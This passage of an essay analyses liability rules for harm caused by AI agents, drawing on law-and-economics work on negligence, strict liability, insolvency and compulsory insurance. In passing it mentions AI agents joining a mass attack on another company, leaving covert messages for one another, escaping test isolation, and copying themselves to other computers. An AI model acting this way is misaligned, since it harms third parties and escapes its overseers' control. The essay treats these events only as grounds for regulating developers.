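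Slabe prefers this offence to the legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis's idea of attributing an AI system's conduct to the company that controls and benefits from it, as if the system were an employee. Under that approach, the quality of the company's safeguards would not affect its guilt. A court would also have to infer a guilty state of mind from a pattern of harmful conduct, which may be hard to prove. Under Slabe's offence, a court would examine evidence about the safeguards in public.

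Legislators would find it difficult to set the threshold. One high enough to exclude ordinary software faults would also exclude most of the incidents of 2026, because they did limited damage. Lowering it enough to cover the attack on Hugging Face might mean also covering a billing agent that overcharges a few thousand customers.

Requiring the company to prove it took care is open to a stronger objection. Slabe rejects absolute liability because convicting a company that did everything right would weaken the condemnation a conviction expresses. But a company that probably took care and can't prove it would also be convicted. Slabe answers, as Canadian law does, that the company holds the evidence. American law can allow this burden, since in *Patterson v. New York* (1977) the US Supreme Court let a state require the accused to prove a defence as long as the prosecutor still proved every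 element of the crime.

Slabe expects few convictions and hopes mainly to change how companies behave. The general idea has attracted some political interest. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that senators from both parties want civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models.

### Fixed lists or an open standard

Slabe's defence uses an open standard, "reasonable", while the RISE Act uses a more detailed rule, a list of documents to publish. Louis Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) points out that a detailed rule takes more work to write, while an open standard takes more work to apply, because everyone has to decide what it means each time. Rules are therefore more efficient for situations that come up often.

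When New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the original RAISE Act in December 2025, she complained that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", and the legislature agreed to changes. A small company has even more reason to want a list of requirements, because it can't afford a lawyer's opinion on every release.

Lists of AI precautions go out of date quickly. In November 2023, Arnold told the Senate that current systems had not shown the ability to act autonomously. Less than three years later, about 700 agents joined an attack on another company. A list written in 2023 would be unlikely to include checking whether agents were leaving each other messages. The Texas statute partly addresses this by referring to the latest version of NIST's guidance, but that helps only if NIST keeps revising the guidance, which it published in July 2024.

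Arnold proposed a duty to test for emergent capabilities, including signs of autonomous action, with an agency updating the details as methods improved. Developers would have to look for surprises, but the law would not have to predict what they would find. The proposal doesn't settle how thoroughly they must test, and an agency can fall behind too. For harm from the most autonomous behaviour, such as a model copying itself to other computers, Arnold wanted liability without fault.

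Lists also encourage box-ticking. Weil wanted developers to ask what would make their systems safe, not which boxes to tick so that the attorney general couldn't prove a violation. But he also objected to an open negligence standard, arguing that it excuses a developer when nobody yet knows a better precaution. He, too, preferred liability without fault.

The incidents of 2026 suggest that both specific rules and a general standard of reasonable care are useful. Anthropic's tests reached the internet because nobody checked the connection. A rule requiring testers to confirm isolation before every dangerous test would have been easy to write and follow, and is unlikely to become outdated soon. OpenAI's worst mistake was restarting its tests two days after finding a serious compromise. No list could have specified how long to wait or what to investigate first, so a court can judge that decision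 only by asking what was reasonable.

A good statute could list a few easy precautions that nearly every developer should take, such as keeping logs and requiring approval before an agent permanently deletes an archive. Failing to take one would count heavily against the developer, as it would under the AI LEAD Act. Taking them all would be evidence of care, but the developer would still have to deal reasonably with anything the list left out.

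### Certification

Some reformers want an expert body to decide in advance whether a developer meets the standard of care. California's SB 813, a 2025 bill, would let the attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI developers and their models. A certificate would give the developer some protection against claims for injury or property damage. Fathom, a non-profit that backed the bill, argued that independent experts could update their requirements faster than legislators.

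Ohio already does something similar for data breaches. Since 2018, a company has had a defence to certain claims if its security programme reasonably conformed to a recognised framework, and it has a year to comply when the framework changes. But certifiers of AI agents have much less experience than security specialists, who have had decades to learn what usually prevents a break-in. Certificates for AI agents therefore deserve less weight for now.

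A more cautious proposal is for certification to shift the burden of proof. In a negligence claim, the injured person already has the burden, so the certificate would add little beyond its value as evidence. In a due-diligence offence, the developer has the burden, so shifting it could matter a lot. Suppose a judge thinks there is a 40% chance that a certified developer took all reasonable steps. If the prosecutor only has to show that carelessness is more likely than not, the developer is still convicted. If the prosecutor has to prove carelessness beyond a reasonable doubt, the developer is acquitted. Legislators who want this approach therefore need to specify how strong the proof must be as well as who has to supply it.

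Laws that accept certification as proof of care also need to control the certifiers. A developer that can choose and pay its certifier will be tempted to pick a lenient one, and certifiers that compete for customers will be tempted to oblige. The attorney general could withdraw approval from a lax certifier, but might not notice the problem until something went wrong.

Unforeseen behaviour is also hard to certify, because a certifier can vouch only for what it examined. If it studied the supplier's protection against hackers but never tested what the supplier's agent deletes, the certificate should have no effect in the patient's case. A certificate should also lapse after a major change to the model or its permissions, and it shouldn't cover what the developer does after a warning. Even if a certifier had approved OpenAI's test environment in April, that approval would have done little to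 excuse restarting the tests in July.

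## How each rule changes spending on safety

Courts apply liability rules after something has gone wrong, but developers set their safety budgets beforehand, with those rules in mind. A rule that treats careful companies fairly may still give them too little reason to be careful, and a harsher rule won't necessarily make them spend more. The usual way to compare the rules comes from the economist Steven Shavell, who asked in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980) which rule leads companies to reduce accidents by the right amount, leaving aside fairness and the cost of trials.

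### One developer, four safety budgets

Suppose a developer is choosing safeguards for an agent that could cause one kind of accident, which would do $500 million of damage. The table shows its options. Amounts throughout this example are in millions of dollars.

| Safety spending | Chance of an accident | Average harm | Total cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 25 | 25 |
| 2 | 2% | 10 | 12 |
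| 6 | 1% | 5 | 11 |
| 15 | 0.8% | 4 | 19 |

Spending 6 is best. Raising spending from 2 to 6 costs 4 and prevents 5 of harm, while raising it from 6 to 15 costs 9 and prevents only 1 more. This comparison applies the Hand formula to each increase in spending.

Under liability without fault, the developer pays for its safeguards and for any accident, so its costs are the figures in the last column and it spends 6. Under negligence, suppose the court correctly treats 6 as reasonable care. A developer that spends 6 pays nothing more, while one that spends 2 also pays for accidents and faces an average cost of 12, so the developer again spends 6. Shavell's survey of the field, *Liability for Accidents* (2005), credits this basic result to a 1973 paper by Brown.

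Negligence requires more of the court, which has to work out that 6 was the right amount and find out what the developer did. The court cannot observe some kinds of care, such as how often a driver checks the mirror (Shavell's example) or, at an AI company, perhaps how attentively engineers read an odd transcript. Negligence gives the company little reason to take such care, whereas liability without fault rewards it, because the company would have to pay for the accidents that care prevents.

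### How much the developer deploys

The rules also differ over who pays for accidents that happen despite proper care. Suppose the developer can sell its agent in several markets, each of which needs its own safeguards and carries its own 1% risk. Every new market costs society 11, and the developer pays all of it under liability without fault but only 6 under negligence. If a market would earn the developer 8, it enters under negligence and stays out under liability without fault. Staying out is better if those earnings are the whole benefit, because society would pay 11 to gain 8.

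Ramakrishnan accepts this reasoning for driving. No court would call a driver careless for choosing a longer, more scenic road, even though the extra miles endanger pedestrians. But he denies that the reasoning applies to AI, because social norms tolerate scenic drives and don't tolerate releasing a system that might do serious harm. He also notes that jury instructions on negligence don't distinguish between doing something carelessly and doing too much of it. He is probably right about the first release of a plainly dangerous model. A jury seems less likely to decide that a company was careful in serving its first 1,000 customers but negligent in accepting the next.

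The objection that liability without fault leaves out benefits to the public applies here too. If the market that earns the developer 8 also gives the public a benefit of 5 that nobody pays for, entering is worth 13 and costs 11, so the negligence rule gives the better result.

Liability rules also affect how careful the injured party is. A clinic that could count on full compensation would have less reason to keep a second copy of its records, so courts need to reduce the award when the clinic was careless. Even then, Shavell shows that no liability rule based only on how careful each side was can lead both sides to engage in their activities the right amount. The choice of rule therefore depends on whose activity it is more important to limit. Patients can do almost nothing about an agent in their clinic's computer, which is a point in favour of liability without fault for harm to bystanders.

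### When the developer can't pay

A company can't lose more than it owns, so a company with $30,000 treats a $100,000 judgment the same as a $30,000 one. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) is about judgment-proof companies, meaning those that can't pay for all the harm they might cause.

Suppose the developer in the example has assets of 250. The table compares the developer's two realistic options under three rules. The due-diligence offence carries a fine of 500, and a careful developer has a 20% chance of failing to prove that it took care.

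| Rule | Assets | Cost of spending 2 | Cost of spending 6 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liability without fault | 500 or more | 12 | 11 | 6 |
| Liability without fault | 250 | 7 | 8.5 | 2 |
| Negligence | 500 or more | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Negligence | 250 | 7 | 6 | 6 |
| Due-diligence offence | 500 or more | 12 | 7 | 6 |
| Due-diligence offence | 250 | 7 | 6.5 | 6 |

Under liability without fault, the poorer developer cuts its safety spending to 2. Spending 4 more would lower its chance of losing 250 by one percentage point, which is worth only 2.5 to it. Under negligence the same 4 removes its liability altogether, which is worth 5.

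The due-diligence offence also works for the poorer developer, but only narrowly. If careful companies failed to prove their care more than 40% of the time, the poorer developer would do better to spend 2 on safety and risk bankruptcy. A court that demands a "fool proof system" could therefore make poorer companies less careful. A fine also doesn't deter a company if the victims' claims would already take everything it owns.

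Under negligence, the developer would rather be careless than spend 6 on safety if its assets are below 200. If its assets are above 400, it spends 6 under either rule. Negligence therefore does better than liability without fault only when assets are between 200 and 400.

Ramakrishnan relies on this argument in preferring negligence for catastrophic risks. In one of his examples, a developer with $5 billion could face a $200 billion disaster. It can choose between three safety programmes:

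- $10 million a year leaves a 1% chance of the disaster.
- $50 million leaves 0.5%.
- $200 million leaves 0.1%.

The example gives no period, so the costs and chances here are taken as yearly. He says negligence gives the developer a significant incentive to adopt the two better programmes, but his own numbers support this only for the $50 million one. If a court would accept nothing less than the $200 million programme, the developer does better with the cheapest, which costs it $10 million plus a 1% chance of losing $5 billion, or $60 million on average. The developer would have to be worth more than $30 billion before the best programme made financial sense. If the court accepted the $50 million programme as reasonable, the developer would adopt it. So a court may get more safety from a company with limited assets by requiring less of it. The largest AI developers are worth far more than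 $30 billion, but some of the disasters people worry about would cost trillions.

The advantage of negligence also depends on causation. The table assumed that a careless developer pays for every accident. Strictly, it should pay only for accidents that proper care would have prevented, as the legal scholar Marcel Kahan pointed out in 1989. A developer that spends 2 instead of 6 raises the risk from 1% to 2%, so half its accidents would have happened anyway. If it escapes liability for those, carelessness costs the poorer developer 4.5 (2 in spending plus 2.5 in expected liability). That is less than the 6 it would spend on proper care, so it spends 2 under negligence as well. Courts that infer causation from carelessness, as in *Zuchowicz*, would restore the incentive to take care.

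Other economists doubt Shavell's result for different reasons. He assumed that taking care requires effort rather than money. According to *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, if care costs money, injurers who cannot pay in full take more care under liability without fault than under negligence. The assumption matters partly because money already spent on safeguards can't be lost in a lawsuit. In the example, this changes the costs too little to alter any choice, but it shows that Shavell's result doesn't always hold. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan (2005), in *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers*, argue that in most cases negligence does not lessen the problems caused by insolvency or by victims who don't sue.

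Victims often have good reason not to sue. Shavell imagines a harm of 100 that is certain to happen unless the injurer spends 1 on a precaution, which cuts the chance of harm to 1%. If suing costs the victim 200, no victim sues, so the injurer skips the precaution and society loses 100. If the injurer expected a lawsuit, he would take the precaution, and the total cost, including legal costs, would average 4. This problem is serious when AI systems do small harms to many people. Estimates Shavell cites suggest that the American liability system costs a dollar or more to run for each dollar that victims receive.

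Optimism about risk has the same effect on a developer as limited assets. A developer with ample assets that believes every risk is half its true size will make the same choices as the one with 250. In *Efficient liability law when parties*, Franzoni studies cases where the injurer and victim disagree about the risk. He finds that the level of care depends on the injurer's view under liability without fault and on the victim's view under negligence. If the injurer is more optimistic, Franzoni's best rule is liability without fault with damages above the actual harm. It isn't obvious that AI companies are optimistic. Kahn relays an Axios report that leading AI executives and researchers privately think a major incident is inevitable, though each may expect it to happen at another company.

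Insolvency can also make a company reckless after its first disaster. Ramakrishnan points out that a developer facing a judgment it can't pay may gamble on a risky new product, because success could save it and another disaster would cost it nothing extra.

### Evidence on liability and insolvency

Anna Alberini and David Austin studied toxic spills in the United States from the late 1980s to the mid-1990s. State laws on cleaning up hazardous waste differed, and some changed during that time, so the researchers could compare spills under liability without fault with spills under negligence, controlling for the amount of industry in each state. They found that liability without fault did not reduce spills uniformly, because its effect varied by chemical. Smaller firms, which had less to lose, also appeared to have taken on more of the dangerous work.

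In an earlier study, Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins estimated that attempts to escape liability had increased the number of small American corporations by about 20% between 1967 and 1980. They compared industries whose workers faced different levels of long-term hazards, such as slow-acting toxic substances. These hazards often lead to claims many years later, by which time a small company may have closed.

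AI developers could do something similar by having a thinly funded subsidiary or contractor run their riskiest tests. But states that choose strict laws may differ from others in ways the statistics don't measure. Frontier AI also needs so much computing power that a tiny company can't easily take over the work. The danger is greater among firms that build agents on other companies' models, since they need little money to start.

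Laboratory experiments avoid the differences between states but are much less realistic. Lewis Kornhauser and Andrew Schotter (1990) had participants choose repeatedly how much to pay to avoid an accident that would cost them money. With a well-set negligence standard, people mostly settled on the required amount. Under liability without fault, they paid too much at first and gradually paid less in later rounds. A developer that has gone years without an accident could also gradually spend less on safety.

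A 2014 experiment by Vera Angelova and colleagues tested liability rules when companies may be unable to pay for the damage they cause. Participants played companies whose safety spending the authorities could not observe. The two rules worked equally well, and spending did not depend on whether a company could cover the damage, although theory often predicts that it does. Participants also took far more care than predicted when they faced no liability, so liability added less than expected. Perhaps they disliked hurting others. Managers may feel the same, but they also answer to investors, and no experiment of this kind can reproduce a race to release a product.

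### When nobody knows the standard

The example assumed that the developer knows a court will demand 6, but no AI developer knows the standard that exactly. Richard Craswell and John Calfee showed in *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (1986) that uncertainty about the standard can either raise or lower spending on safety.

Suppose the developer could also spend 8, which would cut the chance of an accident to 0.9%. That is slightly wasteful, because the extra 2 prevents only 0.5 of expected harm. But if a court would find the developer careless half the time when it spends 6 and never when it spends 8, spending 6 costs it 8.5 on average and spending 8 costs it 8, so it spends too much.

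Now suppose verdicts are much less predictable, and a court would find carelessness 60% of the time if the developer spent nothing, 30% if it spent 2 and 20% if it spent 6. The developer's total cost averages 5 if it spends 2 and 7 if it spends 6. It spends too little, because spending three times as much barely improves its chances in court.

AI law is currently probably closer to the unpredictable case, since juries have decided hardly any claims about agents. The harm to safety spending in the second example also comes from leniency towards careless companies. If courts always found spending 2 careless, a developer that could pay damages would spend 6, no matter how often courts wrongly found that careless too. Wrongly condemning careful companies is unfair and may discourage deployment, but among solvent companies it harms safety spending less than excusing careless ones does.

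Clearer standards would help, which is one argument for having legislatures list a few basic precautions. Ramakrishnan adds that negligence gives a company's lawyers more influence, because they can tell its leaders that following or exceeding best practice offers some protection from ruin. They can't make that argument under liability without fault, and under negligence they can make it only if they have some idea what the courts would accept.

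### Research into new safeguards

The rules so far have governed spending on known safeguards. With AI, it may matter more whether they encourage anyone to invent better ones.

Suppose research costing 1 would halve the remaining risk, from 1% to 0.5%, with no other change in spending. Society's total cost falls from 11 to 9.5. Under liability without fault, the developer keeps that saving of 1.5, so it does the research. Under negligence, it was already paying nothing for accidents, so the research would raise its costs from 6 to 7. Under the due-diligence offence, the research would save the developer only 0.5 in fines it might wrongly have to pay, which is less than the research costs.

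A negligence rule can even leave a developer worse off for doing research, because courts may come to expect any safeguard that succeeds. But it still rewards research that lowers the cost of existing safeguards. If spending 1 on research cut the cost of the same protection from 6 to 4, the developer would fund the research under any of these rules, for a net saving of 1.

In practice, the gap is smaller than the arithmetic suggests. Customers may pay more for a safer product. A court might also find that a developer with a large research budget was careless to spend none of it on a known danger, but it would struggle to say what discoveries that spending would have led to.

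Liability without fault can also leave safety research underfunded, because rivals can copy a discovery without paying for it. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, lists these spillovers and the high initial cost of safety research among the reasons AI companies do too little of it. Making each company pay for its own accidents doesn't reward it for preventing other companies' accidents. Public grants or jointly funded research would address this problem more directly.

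W. Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore (1993) studied how liability affects research by comparing large American manufacturers with different liability insurance costs. At the average level in their sample, liability raised spending on product research, relative to sales, by 15%. At very high levels, it lowered that spending. They counted all product research, so the figure doesn't show how much of the extra work improved safety, and the manufacturers mostly understood their products better than AI developers understand theirs. Still, the study gives reason not to assume that more liability always increases research or always reduces it.

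### Why liability can discourage looking

Jennifer Arlen, a law professor, showed in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (1994) that making a company liable for its employees' crimes can discourage it from policing them. Policing prevents some crimes but also helps the authorities detect the rest. If the second effect raises the company's expected liability more than the first lowers it, the company saves money by not policing.

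The same applies to a developer that monitors its agents. Suppose the agents cause $30 million of harm a year, and victims can trace 20% of it to the developer, which pays $6 million. Good monitoring would prevent a third of the incidents, reducing the harm to $20 million. But its records would also let victims trace 80% of the remaining harm, so the developer would pay $16 million. Monitoring would therefore reduce the harm to the public by $10 million a year but increase the developer's liability by the same amount, before counting the cost of the monitoring itself.

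A large enough discount can reverse this. The developer gains from monitoring only if the discount brings its payments below the $6 million it would have paid without monitoring, which is 37.5% of the full $16 million. If the monitoring costs $1 million a year, the payments have to fall below about 31% of the full amount.

Discounting compensation to reward a developer's good behaviour would make victims pay for the reward. It is fairer to keep compensation in full and fine developers for incidents they failed to detect or report. With the numbers above, the fine would have to exceed 1.67 times the harm. For an incident that did $10 million of damage, that is nearly $17 million, far above the $1 million maximum in California's SB 53.

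Ramakrishnan suggests several penalties for legislatures to consider. A developer found liable for an injury would pay extra damages if it had failed to discover and disclose the incident, or had not hired independent evaluators to investigate risks of that kind. After a catastrophe, directors of a company without such evaluators could be personally liable. He doubts that these penalties would fully remove the incentive to stay ignorant.

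Under liability without fault, a company has more reason to avoid creating evidence that its product caused harm, because that evidence is enough to make it pay. In cases of negligence and due-diligence offences, courts can count missing tests and records against the developer, but only if the victim or prosecutor can show that its system was involved.

The US Environmental Protection Agency's audit policy can waive the entire punitive part of a fine for companies that find a violation through systematic checks, report it promptly and fix it, though the agency can still recover what they gained by breaking the rule. Alexander Pfaff and Chris William Sanchirico (2004) compared the violations that companies reported with those that the agency found itself, and found that the reported ones were typically minor, often paperwork failures. Companies that audit themselves may have few serious violations,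 or they may not report them. Either way, an AI regulator shouldn't judge a reporting scheme by the number of reports it receives. It should also reserve the largest discounts for incidents that outsiders would probably never have discovered.

### When one company makes the model and another sells the product

The developer in the example made and sold its own agent, but many AI products involve at least two companies, one that makes the model and one that builds something with it. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, October 2026) analyses a model maker that sells access to several competing firms. Both the model maker and the firms can pay for extra safety training, which makes accidents rarer, though each additional dollar helps less than the last. In the basic version of the analysis, only the firms bear the cost of accidents. The model maker still benefits from safety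 because it can charge more for access to a safer model, but it doesn't capture the whole gain, so it may invest too little.

Tsoy then makes the model maker liable as well. Dividing the existing liability between the companies changes only the access fee, because the model maker passes on its share. Adding new liability makes accidents more expensive, so preventing them is more worthwhile. But it also makes the business less profitable, so everyone sells less and has less reason to invest in it.

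Safety spending in this model rises and falls with (1 − *c* − *u*)(*b* + *r*). Here 1 is the most any customer would pay, *c* is the ordinary cost of supplying the product, and *b* is the existing accident costs that training can reduce. The new liability consists of *r*, which training can reduce, and *u*, which it can't.

If *c* = 0.5 and *b* = 0.02, the product is 0.010 before the change. If the new liability has *r* = 0.01 and *u* = 0.05, the product rises to 0.0135 and safety spending goes up. If *u* is 0.2 instead, the product falls to 0.009 and spending goes down. Making a developer pay for harm that no training could prevent may therefore reduce what it spends on preventing avoidable harm. This favours rules that excuse unavoidable accidents, at least if the aim is safer AI systems rather than fewer of them.

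A study of medical implants by Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo (2022) gives some support to the worry about profits. When American suppliers of the plastics used in implants suddenly faced a much greater risk of lawsuits, patenting of new implants fell sharply compared with other medical technology, while the suppliers' own patenting of plastics did not change significantly. But implants were a tiny part of those suppliers' business, so they could easily stop selling to implant makers. A company that depends on selling access to its model would find it much harder to stop serving its customers.

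Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks and assumes, in effect, that companies can pay what they owe. If the clinic's supplier is a small firm that one lawsuit would bankrupt, its contract with the model maker can't cover the patient's claim, and giving the model maker a share of the liability does matter. The model maker has more to lose and can often require its customers to use safeguards.

### Compulsory insurance

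Several of these problems arise because companies can't pay the damages they owe, and the usual proposal is compulsory insurance. A judgment-proof company has little reason to buy insurance voluntarily. In the example, a developer that spends 6 on safety and buys full cover at a fair price would pay 11 in total. The developer with assets of 250 pays only 7 without insurance, because its victims bear the rest of the risk.

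If the law required the developer to insure against the full harm of 500, and the insurer based the premium on the developer's safeguards, the developer would pay 11 in total if it spent 6 on safety and 12 if it spent 2. It would therefore spend 6, and would take the cost of the harm into account when deciding how widely to sell. But Shavell shows that compulsory insurance can make things worse if the insurer can't observe how careful its customer is. The premium would then be the same whatever the developer did, so the developer would spend nothing on safety. The chance of an accident would be 5% and the total cost 25, compared with 12 without insurance, when the developer spent 2. Insurers can reduce the problem by making the customer pay part of each claim, but a developer with few assets can't pay a large part.

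A simpler policy would ban companies with too few assets from dangerous work. Shavell (2005) examined such requirements, and his earlier paper explains the main objection. A chemical plant that could cause millions of dollars of damage might cause only $100,000 a year on average. Requiring its owner to have $2 million in assets would exclude companies that could easily pay that average. For AI, the rule would also protect the largest developers from smaller competitors.

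The best evidence that compulsory cover can work comes from Texas. Many small oil companies had gone bankrupt and left the state to plug their abandoned wells. In the early 2000s, Texas began requiring companies to buy bonds of $25,000 to $250,000, depending on the number of wells, under which a bond company would pay the state if the driller didn't. Judson Boomhower's *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (2019) tracked companies in state records before and after the change. About 6% of producers left the industry almost immediately, and they tended to have bad environmental records. The number of abandoned wells fell by roughly 70% and violations of water-protection rules by about 25%. Larger companies took over most of the lost production.

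Oil wells are much easier to insure than AI agents. Bond companies had decades of records and could look at a well to see whether it was plugged. An insurer of AI agents would have few past claims to study, and the product might change every month. The Texas bonds also covered a modest and predictable bill. The result is encouraging for the clinic's supplier, whose worst accidents would be serious but limited, but it provides little evidence about catastrophes.

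*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes copying the liability rules for nuclear power. Developers would be liable, even without fault, for catastrophes and for events that could easily have become catastrophes. Only developers would be liable, their liability would be capped, and they would have to insure against it. The cap is meant to keep premiums affordable, and Trout thinks raising it far beyond about $200 billion would mostly reduce deployment rather than increase care.

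Trout expects insurers to do much of what a regulator does, because they could not rely on statistics about such rare events. American nuclear insurers send specialist engineers to inspect plants. Nuclear companies also insure some risks through a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, which requires its members to join an industry body that inspects them. When one company did not heed that body's warnings, the body helped force out its chief executive by passing the warnings to the company's board and the government regulator.

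The later article is more cautious. Trout collects cases in which insurers improved safety and others in which they cut prices to win customers, or encouraged box-ticking and concealment. Trout concludes that insurance for AI should cover only catastrophes and only a few major developers, ideally through a single specialised insurer or mutual. Developers could not meet the requirement with a "captive", an insurer owned by the company it insures. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks and so has an interest in the subject, but the company did not fund the article.

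The US government also licenses and inspects nuclear plants, so it is hard to tell how much of their safety record is due to insurance. A single insurer for all the leading AI developers would have the power to demand good safeguards, but little risk of losing customers to a competitor if it demanded the wrong ones. It might also depend on the developers for most of its technical knowledge.

Compulsory insurance therefore makes most sense where the insurer can check what precautions the insured takes. The clinic's supplier could show an insurer its deletion logs, its approval settings and a test of its backups, and get a lower premium for each. If the insurer had no right to see any of these, the supplier could be careless without paying a higher premium.
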